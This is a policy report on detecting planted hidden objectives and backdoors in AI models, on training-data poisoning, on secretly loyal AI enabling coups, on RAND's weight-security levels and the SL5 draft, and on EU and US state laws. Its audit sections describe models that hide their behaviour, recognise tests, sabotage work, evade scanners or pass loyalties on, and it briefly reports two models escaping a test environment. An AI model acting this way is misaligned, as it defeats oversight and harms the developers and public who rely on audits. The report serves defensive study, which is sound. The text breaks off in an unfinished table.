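*AuditBench* used an AI agent in place of human teams, because an agent can repeat the search many times. The researchers produced 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and further trained each version not to admit its behaviour. One behaviour was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

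Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. With the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied inputs, it succeeded in 58 per cent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. The agent's average success rate across the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best resembles future advanced models. A legislature that wanted to require a certain detection rate would face the same uncertainty.

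Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest. If investigations were independent and each had a 35.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 89 per cent of the time. But some behaviours were much harder to find than others, so an audit that misses an objective once may well miss it again. Using chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. Among the easiest group of models, it found an opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

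All 56 models had a hidden objective, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor misses one but not how often it raises a false alarm. The benchmark also allows ten guesses, which is a more lenient standard than a court would apply. A regulator with ten suspicions about a company's model, at least nine of them wrong, would have reason to investigate further but could not yet impose a penalty.

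### Testing behaviour

Auditors call these conversations black-box tests, because the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. They suit behaviour that appears often. If a planted behaviour shows up in a fraction f of the test questions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent questions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An auditor needs to ask about 29 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that appears in one answer in ten. The number rises to about 3,000 if the behaviour appears in one answer in a thousand, and to about 3 million if it appears in one in a million. Auditors can therefore easily catch a bias that affects every political answer, but may never trigger a backdoor that depends on a rare condition.

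By the same arithmetic, an auditor who asks 3,000 questions and sees nothing wrong can be 95 per cent confident only that the behaviour appears in fewer than about one in a thousand questions of that kind. The test reveals little about how the model would answer questions the auditor did not think to ask. A certificate that a model "passed" such a test could mislead buyers unless it described what the auditor tested.

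Auditors can improve their chances by testing the model in the situations where an attacker would want it to misbehave. Anthropic's saboteur models did most of their damage in work for Anthropic, and some showed little sign of sabotage elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that these models would be hard to distinguish from benign ones without realistic examples of the company's work. An outside auditor would therefore need to see how the company uses its model, including the instructions, tools and typical tasks the model is given.

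An ordinary customer's account may also be too limited for an audit. Some of the more successful tools in *AuditBench* let the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer, or run the model outside its usual chat format. Companies don't always offer customers these options, so a law would have to grant them to auditors explicitly.

Even a realistic test may fail if the model can recognise it. Treutlein and colleagues warn that such a model might behave well during an audit and sabotage real work afterwards, though they did not study one. This would be a particular problem with an AGI, which might be better at recognising tests than its auditors are at disguising them.

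### Inspecting the model's internals

Someone with a copy of the weights can also watch what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. These white-box methods work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. The simplest is a linear probe, which turns the activations into a single score:

s = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, and researchers choose the numbers w and b so that the score is high when a planted behaviour is active. Lamerton and Roger report that MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that probes like this can detect models of the *Sleeper Agents* type. It is not yet known whether the probes would work on models trained to resist detection.

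A probe can monitor a model while people use it, but an auditor would rather know before release whether the model has a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several typical properties of backdoored models and lays the groundwork for a practical scanner that looks for them in open-weight models. According to AI News, the scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through the company's servers. Anyone may download and scan an open-weight model, but an outsider needs the developer's permission or a legal right to scan a closed one.

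Attackers can also study scanners. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, claims to have found signs of the condition that triggers a backdoor by reading the model's weights without running it. An auditor would therefore not have to guess the condition first. But Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows about the scan can defeat it. The paper is a preprint by a single author, so both results need independent confirmation. If the second holds, regulators should avoid writing one particular scan into law, because attackers would know which method to prepare for.

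A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to repair it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal signals reliably appeared when the backdoor was active, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. Other signals had some control over it. AI News reports that the main option for a model that fails Microsoft's scan is to discard it. A regulator may therefore have to order a company to withdraw a model and return to an earlier version, which is much more expensive than correcting it.

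Researchers disagree about how much access to a model's internals adds. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and that white-box methods can often find what such tests miss. In *AuditBench*, however, the agent did best with black-box tools. White-box tools raised its average success on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but slightly lowered its success on models with the stronger training against confessing.

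The *AuditBench* result depends partly on how well the agent used its tools. In one case, internal signals pointed to programming competitions, a clue to the model's habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another, signals related to AI regulation helped the agent find the model's opposition to regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Most of the hidden behaviours also appeared in fairly ordinary conversations. An attacker would probably make the behaviour appear only under rarer conditions, and inspecting the model's internals might then matter more. The evidence does not justify relying on chat or internal inspection alone, so an auditor should have access to both.

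### Records of the training data

An auditor can also search the training data for poisoned documents instead of looking for their effects. Developers already filter their training data, but a filter has to be extraordinarily accurate to keep out a few hundred documents. A filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents still lets through 250 out of 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that 250,000 poisoned documents would be only about 0.0003 per cent of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that Souly and colleagues' finding about 250 documents also holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any tested in that study, which nobody has shown.

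A stricter filter also throws away harmless text that the model could have learned from. Some poisoned data looks harmless, and Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned data even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

Records can help when filters miss harmful data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record where and when they collected each piece of public data, which model wrote any machine-written text, and every later change. They also recommend that more than one person approve changes to a dataset. These measures do not show whether a document is harmful, but once someone notices strange behaviour in a finished model, an investigator can use the records to look for its source and to identify other models trained on the same data.

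The records could help a jury decide whether an employee's harmful change was really a mistake. A law could require companies to keep them for several years and prohibit anyone from altering them.

However, complete records do not prove that the model came from the data they describe. An auditor cannot simply repeat the training and compare the results, because training the same model twice does not normally produce identical weights. The developer could instead save every intermediate step, although Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require an impractical amount of storage. They recommend research into training that an auditor can reproduce exactly. Unless training can be reproduced this way, an auditor has to accept some of the developer's account on trust.

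### What a law would have to give an auditor

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | A customer's account | Bias and other frequent behaviour | Unlikely to meet a rare condition |
| Realistic tests | The instructions, tools and tasks the model has in use | Misbehaviour in particular kinds of work | The model may recognise the test |
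| Inspection of internals | The weights and enough computing power | Signs of a backdoor whose condition is unknown | An attacker may know the method |
| Data audit | The training data and records of changes to it | Poisoned material and who added it | Too much data, and some poison looks harmless |
| Comparison of hashes | Reliable hashes of the audited and deployed models | A model swap after the audit | Cannot show that the training was clean |

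A right to audit does little good if it gives the auditor only the access a customer has. An auditor with the weights and the training data can do much more, but someone might steal any extra copy of the weights. To avoid making one, the auditor could work on the developer's machines, under the same physical and network security as the staff. The training data and filters should also stay confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can design poisoned data that gets past it.

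The company must also not be able to give the auditor a clean model and its customers a different one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the hash of the model in use matches that of the approved version, ideally through hardware that enforces the check. Companies update their models often, so the law would have to specify which changes require a new audit.

An audit finding should not be enough for a conviction. Even the benign models at Anthropic behaved badly enough to raise some suspicion, and the open-weight model behind *AuditBench* had odd behaviors that nobody had planted. A finding could justify delaying a release or searching the company's records, and prosecutors could then look for evidence that someone deliberately planted the objective.

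Since no method can certify that a model is clean, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do if someone had corrupted it. A company might give the model only narrow tasks, run it on isolated machines and monitor what it does. A government could also buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work. A law could require such limits for the most sensitive uses, even for a model that had done well in its audit.

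### When the company's leaders plant the loyalty

All these checks are harder to apply when the person who planted the objective runs the company. Lamerton and Roger report that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems secretly loyal to an institution's leaders are a key risk factor for a seizure of power. In an ordinary coup, the leader needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems did much of their work and were secretly loyal to one person, far fewer people would be able to refuse.

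The leader would first have to plant the loyalty, and governments and companies would then have to rely on the model for important work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. But using a chatbot to draft letters does not give it control over soldiers or weapons, so a coup of this kind would require governments to hand over much more control. A loyal model could do harm before then. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a chief executive might use one to influence policy and public debate.

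The loyalty could also carry over to later models. Anthropic uses its existing models to produce training data, write research code and assess new models, according to Treutlein and colleagues. A corrupted model used for this work might pass its loyalty on to its successor or give that successor a favourable assessment. Nobody has shown that a model could do this reliably.

Sceptics can object that too many people would have to stay silent. Suppose each person who knows about the plan independently has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in any year. The 5 per cent is invented, but at that rate the chance that someone reveals the plan within a year is about 40 per cent if ten people know and over 99 per cent if a hundred do.

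| People who know | Chance that it stays secret for one year | For three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.05% |

On these figures, a plan that needed 50 knowing participants would almost certainly be discovered. The leader would also find it hard to test the loyalty, because every trial would risk revealing it to the staff who test the model. Other employees, unaware of the loyalty, would then keep training and updating the model and might weaken it by accident.

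Far fewer people might know the secret than work on the model. One engineer might prepare unusual training data and another approve it as a routine request from above, without either knowing its purpose. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing information in this way as a defence, with separate teams working on different data filters so that no single insider understands them all, but they acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few people who do. People may also keep a secret longer than the table suggests if they share in the profits or fear prosecution. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, for example, lasted for years.

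The objection will also weaken if AI systems do more of the training of new models. An executive could then give the task to an AI agent instead of an engineer who might object or go to the authorities. A log of the agent's instructions might be the only evidence, so an outside auditor would need access to it that the executive could not block.

It may also be hard to say which loyalties are illegal. News organisations already have editorial policies, and companies restrict what their employees may say. An AI company that openly trains its model to recommend its own products is doing something similar. A law could avoid judging each preference by requiring companies to disclose whose interests they have trained a model to favour. The offence would then be deliberately hiding this from users and auditors, whether a junior engineer or the chief executive ordered it. Such a law would not have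 settled who was responsible for the Grok prompt change, but it would have given investigators a reason to demand the evidence.

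## Protecting weights and training pipelines: the five security levels and the SL5 standard

An audit can find tampering only after it happens, whereas good security keeps thieves and saboteurs away from the model. This matters most when courts can't reach the attacker and the company can't recall a stolen copy. People who work on AI security often describe it using five levels, which RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

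The researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security staff, employees of leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. Their report covers only the theft of weights, not data poisoning or other tampering. Many of its measures also make tampering harder, but limiting how fast data can leave, which some of the experts thought extremely useful, does not.

### Thirty-eight routes to a model's weights

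RAND counted 38 routes that someone could use to steal a model, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Routes | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in its encryption |
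| Going around the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a machine |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

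Attackers have already used most of these routes, usually against other kinds of organisation. A company has to defend against all nine groups, because the attacker chooses the route. If an engineer forgets a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal that copy however well the company guards the main one.

The experts also scored how feasible each route was for each of five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. They judged eight routes infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. These scores are informed guesses. The experts largely agreed about less capable attackers but agreed much less about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

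According to RAND, a spy recruiting an employee can pretend to work for somebody else and invent a purpose that suits the employee. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might hear that leaking a file will slow it down. Such an employee may never learn that a foreign government benefits, and the espionage charge that failed against Linwei Ding requires them to intend or know it. Although RAND's report does not discuss this, a recruiter who hides their employer may therefore protect the employee from the more serious charge and give them less reason to be afraid.

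### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption of the weights; a log of who accesses them; a second login step besides the password |
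| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for logging in; outside specialists test the defences |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encrypted computation; at least a day's wait before sensitive changes take effect |
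| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; very few permitted suppliers; eight independent layers of defence |

SL3 is the first level that addresses insider threats. A company at SL2 may be well protected against outsiders but have little defence against its own engineers, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

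The same state could carry out either an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on how badly it wanted the model. The leading states can run more than 100 SL4 attacks a year, but only a handful of SL5 attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attack to an effort by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

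RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the four levels below it. A system at any of those four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could reach SL5 yet, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND also describes its lists of measures as rough benchmarks rather than a complete standard, so a company could implement every SL3 measure and still be vulnerable to an SL3 attack.

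### The SL5 standard

The non-profit SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into something a company could build. Its first draft, from March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, the catalogue requires two people for certain commands but lets each organisation choose which commands. The overlay instructs AI companies to concentrate on commands that involve their most capable models or the encryption keys that protect them.

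The task force wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It therefore began with the measures that take years to prepare.

The draft standard puts buildings first because physical protection is hard to add later. It borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that blocks radio signals. Wireless devices are banned, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them. Anyone entering passes through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow them in.

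The hardware controls mainly concern AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models. Each chip must block the computer it sits in from accessing its memory, run only code with a valid signature and resist physical tampering. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacturing starts, so AI companies need to ask for them years ahead.

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Ding didn't tell Google about either of the Chinese companies he was involved with, so such a rule helps only if someone checks compliance. Only people at the highest level may enter the most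 secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

Unlike RAND's report, the draft covers integrity as well as confidentiality. It treats poisoned training data as malicious code, and requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until they have screened it. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which suggests that screening could fail even if it missed only a few hundred documents.

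SL5 needs most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks, but the draft leaves mapping them to AI companies for later revisions. Those revisions are also meant to address AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, which the draft treats as a new type of insider. The draft does not settle how fast data may leave, or whether a network link between distant sites can be secure against a state attacker.

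### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL2, researchers may still make copies, but the company must either block copies that break its security rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the company stores the weights in a few central places, and researchers can no longer make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, such as one for a new data centre.

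A company can also reduce the number of people with access to the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights if the system limited how much data the code could send out. Everyone else would use the model through software that returns answers but never the weights.

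The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Restricting access hinders researchers less if better software lets them run experiments without seeing the weights.

Restricting access makes both theft and outside tampering harder, but it also leaves fewer witnesses if a chief executive wants to plant a secret loyalty. One of RAND's SL4 measures partly addresses this. Every employee should know how to report suspected illegitimate access and be able to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, when a senior official is involved.

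### Two-person approval

Requiring a second approver lowers risk because two people would have to be willing to make the same harmful change. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) of being willing to approve a harmful change in a given year. The risk from an employee who can make the change alone is then 1 in 100. If a second employee must also approve it, and the two employees' honesty is independent, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000.

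The general rule is

P(both approve) = P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first has)

The second probability is as small as the first only if the two people are independent. Several ordinary situations make it much larger.

| Invented situation | Chance that the harmful change goes through |
|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent people | 1 in 10,000 |
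| The first has a 10% chance of controlling the second's account | about 1 in 920 |
| The first can choose an accomplice from 20 colleagues | about 1 in 550 |
| The second approves 30% of changes without reading them | about 1 in 330 |
| The second always does what the first says | 1 in 100 |

Collusion is a bigger danger when people can pick their own reviewers. The chance that a given colleague is corrupt is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 is corrupt is about 18 per cent. A company can remove most of this added risk by having the system assign reviewers at random. In the last row, a manager tells a subordinate to approve, so the second signature adds no protection.

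An outsider who breaks into two employees' computers could propose a change from one account and approve it from the other overnight, even if neither employee is corrupt. To prevent this, SL4 includes a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that guards the weights and putting it into effect, so that other people have time to see it. RAND also warns against any feature that lets someone force a change through without approval, since the attacker would use it. The SL5 draft requires at least one of the people who approve an operation on the weights to come from the highest sensitivity level.

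The same arithmetic explains why the higher levels call for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each layer, two layers would reduce the chance to 1 in 100 and eight to 1 in 100 million. The last figure is unrealistically low, because the eight layers could all share a flaw, for example if one team designed them using parts from one supplier. This is why the SL5 draft requires companies to encrypt traffic between sites twice, with devices from different suppliers.

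### Encrypted computation

Encryption easily protects weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip normally cannot compute with encrypted numbers, so anyone who controls the machine can read the weights while they are in use. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The chip keeps the key in a sealed area, decrypts the weights there, and runs only approved code, which outputs answers but never the weights or the key. Even an administrator with full control of the rest of the computer should then be unable to read them.

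RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. Gaps remained at the time of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues report that even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone.

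Confidential computing protects a corrupted model as well as a clean one. If a saboteur poisoned the training data, the chip will still run the poisoned model and keep it secret. That secrecy may make the sabotage harder to discover, unless the company gives auditors another way to examine the weights.

### Signed code and logs that nobody can edit

In the most secure part of an SL5 network, only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run. Researchers may not type commands there directly. This protects integrity more directly than most of the other measures, because an intruder who reaches the machines still can't run a program that changes the weights. It does not stop a malicious change that authorised people sign.

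Companies can also check for changes that bypassed the approval process. At SL3, a company keeps a protected reference copy of the software that guards its weights and frequently checks the software in use against it. RAND notes that a company could extend this method to the rest of the system.

The logs need protection too, since an intruder will want to erase the evidence. At SL4, the monitoring system sends its logs to a separate network through a device that physically carries data in only one direction. Someone who takes over the monitored machine can add false entries but cannot delete true ones already sent.

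The SL5 draft adds a record, useful in poisoning cases, of which version of the screening software checked each piece of data. When detection improves, the company can find and recheck the data that passed an older version.

There is still little guidance on integrity elsewhere. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that use AI, warns that altered weights could make a model perform worse or enable targeted attacks. But the controls it recommends for weights are mainly encryption and restricted access, and almost all the threats it lists alongside them are forms of theft. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that industry and government neglect integrity.

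### How fast a model can leave

Large models are slow to copy over a slow connection. If a model takes up S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, copying it takes

t = 8S / r

seconds, because a byte is eight bits. A model of 1 terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days, which gives the company three months to notice.

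The limit on outgoing data has to be in the hardware, for instance in a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder who controls the software could raise any limit set by it. RAND suggests that at SL4 the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 12,700 bits per second, so copying all the weights would take 20 years.

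A thief may not need a full copy. Models often still work well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, which cuts a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the data a thief must copy to 62.5 gigabytes and the time needed from 20 years to 15 months. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

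The experts debated these limits heatedly. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both could be partly right, depending on who uses the model. Suppose a model sends each user 100 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each. Each user then needs 3,200 bits per second, so a limit of 12,700 bits per second would serve about four users at once. Compressing the text would help, but not enough for a product with millions of customers. The company could run many separate copies, each with its own limit, but it would then have to guard them all. The limit is much easier to accept for a model that only the company's own researchers use.

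RAND warns that the approach may also fail if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, because a small file transfers quickly even over a slow connection.

None of this hinders a saboteur, because the limit applies to outgoing data, and a harmful change comes in from outside or starts with someone already inside. The change can also be tiny. The sizes in the last three rows below are invented but realistic.

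| What the attacker moves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, going out | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A file of changes to the weights, coming in | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 250 poisoned documents, coming in | 1.25 megabytes | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A new line in the system prompt, coming in | 200 bytes | Under a millisecond | 2 milliseconds |

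Limiting incoming data as well would not prevent alteration, because a developer needs to bring in enormous amounts of text for training. The developer has to rely instead on checking what comes in and who approved it.

### Where the companies stand

In May 2025, no leading AI company said publicly which level it had reached, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the task force's co-leader. She estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She had dealt with the companies directly, but this was an informal guess, and she was campaigning for better security. The companies may also have improved a great deal since then.

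There is firmer evidence that nobody had fully reached SL5 by March 2026, when the draft appeared. Commercial chips still lacked some of the features the draft requires, so a company that depended on them could not have complied. The SL5 network also has no connection to the outside world, so the draft does not protect a model that customers can use over the internet, even if its developer follows every other rule.

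The incidents of the past few years are harder to interpret. Ding's thefts did not involve weights, and Google may have changed its monitoring since. The escape of two OpenAI models from their test environment in July 2026 is a warning about relying on isolation that nobody has tried hard enough to break, though it does not show that OpenAI's weights were easy to steal. SL4 includes a test of isolation in which software that the company places beside its own weights keeps trying to reach the internet.

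Companies also publish safety frameworks, which promise stronger security as their models become more capable. These promises mean little unless the company says which attackers it expects to stop, and the attackers it excludes matter just as much. A company that claims to stop criminals but excludes sophisticated insiders has not claimed SL3, because RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates in the same class. A company that excludes states has claimed SL3 at most. It also matters whether the promise covers secret changes to a model or only theft, and whether anyone outside the company has tested its security.

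### Whether SL5 is possible, and what it would cost

Some experts told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop everyone. Given this disagreement, nobody can be confident about how much protection the highest levels provide.

Thiergart replies that better security at least makes attacks far more expensive. Even imperfect protection can matter a lot. Suppose that a determined state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model in any year, and that stronger security reduces this to 10 per cent. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft falls from 97 per cent to 41 per cent. A company protecting ordinary trade secrets would be very pleased with that improvement. If the model were an AGI that could do catastrophic damage in the wrong hands, 41 per cent would still be an alarming risk, though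 delaying a theft might give governments time to prepare.

A more practical objection is that such strict security would hamper research. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto product decisions. Thiergart herself thinks the government's usual methods would not work for AI companies. Security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not US citizens, and few would move to a remote data centre in the desert. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would also slow the work too much for the companies to stay competitive.

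The SL5 draft addresses some of these objections. It allows a secure office in San Francisco to connect to a data centre elsewhere, and outside the most protected areas researchers can run experimental code without a full review. Thiergart and colleagues also have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less revenue by cutting the model off from the internet.

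This answer works less well for people who study a model's internals. They need to work with the weights directly, and in the draft's most secure areas they could not try out an idea without first getting the code tested and signed. RAND notes that popular software for this research would break even its SL3 rules, because it gives full access to the weights. Auditors use some of the same research methods to look for backdoors, so a company that makes its models harder to steal could also make a hidden objective harder to find. It would help to build suitable tools for use inside the secure area.

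A company that accepts all these costs alone may also fall behind its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Thiergart suggests that governments reward good security, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

Even perfect protection for weights would not protect the knowledge of how to build them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a valuable technique can leak in a conversation because it may be short enough to remember. A state that learned enough of these techniques could train its own model without stealing weights, although it would still need chips and data.

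Private companies also cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet people well enough for SL5. Government help is also risky, because a state can be the malicious actor. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, and warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home.

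The draft also lets a company's chief security officer, or the manager responsible for a site's security, certify that the company's buildings meet the standard. The draft lists this as an open question, since government accreditation might be more meaningful. Self-certification is least reliable when the threat is the company's own leadership, because a chief executive who wants to alter a model in secret can usually replace the person who signs the certificate.

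## Laws that make developers protect their models: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

Until recently, AI companies could decide for themselves how well to protect their models. Four laws limit that freedom. The relevant part of the EU AI Act took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four place duties on the developer, who is much easier to find than a thief or saboteur. Their main weakness is that, at least under the three state laws, a developer who discovers tampering often doesn't have to report it to anyone.

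### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines it runs on.

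The act does not define "adequate". Its explanatory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, extend the protection to the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate. They mention leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggest securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights. That should cover poisoned training data, although the notes do not name secret alteration.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. A company must either use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 or show in some other way that its protection is adequate. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

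Under that chapter, each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, lists protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats among the measures that may follow from the goal. The chapter also covers physical security, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

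Roughly speaking, RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders and non-state attackers. A company can adopt that level explicitly, and a framework available from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, requires at least SL3, with a higher level for riskier models. But the code lets each company set its own security goal, so a company could argue that it does not expect an attack by a state, though this would be hard to believe from a developer of the most advanced models.

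### Three American states

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The phrase covers tampering as well as theft, and insiders as well as outsiders, so three legislatures have at least written protection against tampering into law.

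However, the duty covers only weights. The laws do not require a framework to cover system prompts, which someone tampered with in Grok's case, or the other code around a model, which someone tampered with in Amazon Q's case. They also do not mention training data in this context, though poisoning the data is one way to change the weights.

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a company must follow the framework it publishes. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

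The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

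The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and make no copies.

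Under the Illinois law, the duty to report incidents begins in January 2027, but the framework and the audit are not due until January 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* dates the security duty to 2027, but that duty is part of the framework, so it starts in 2028.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
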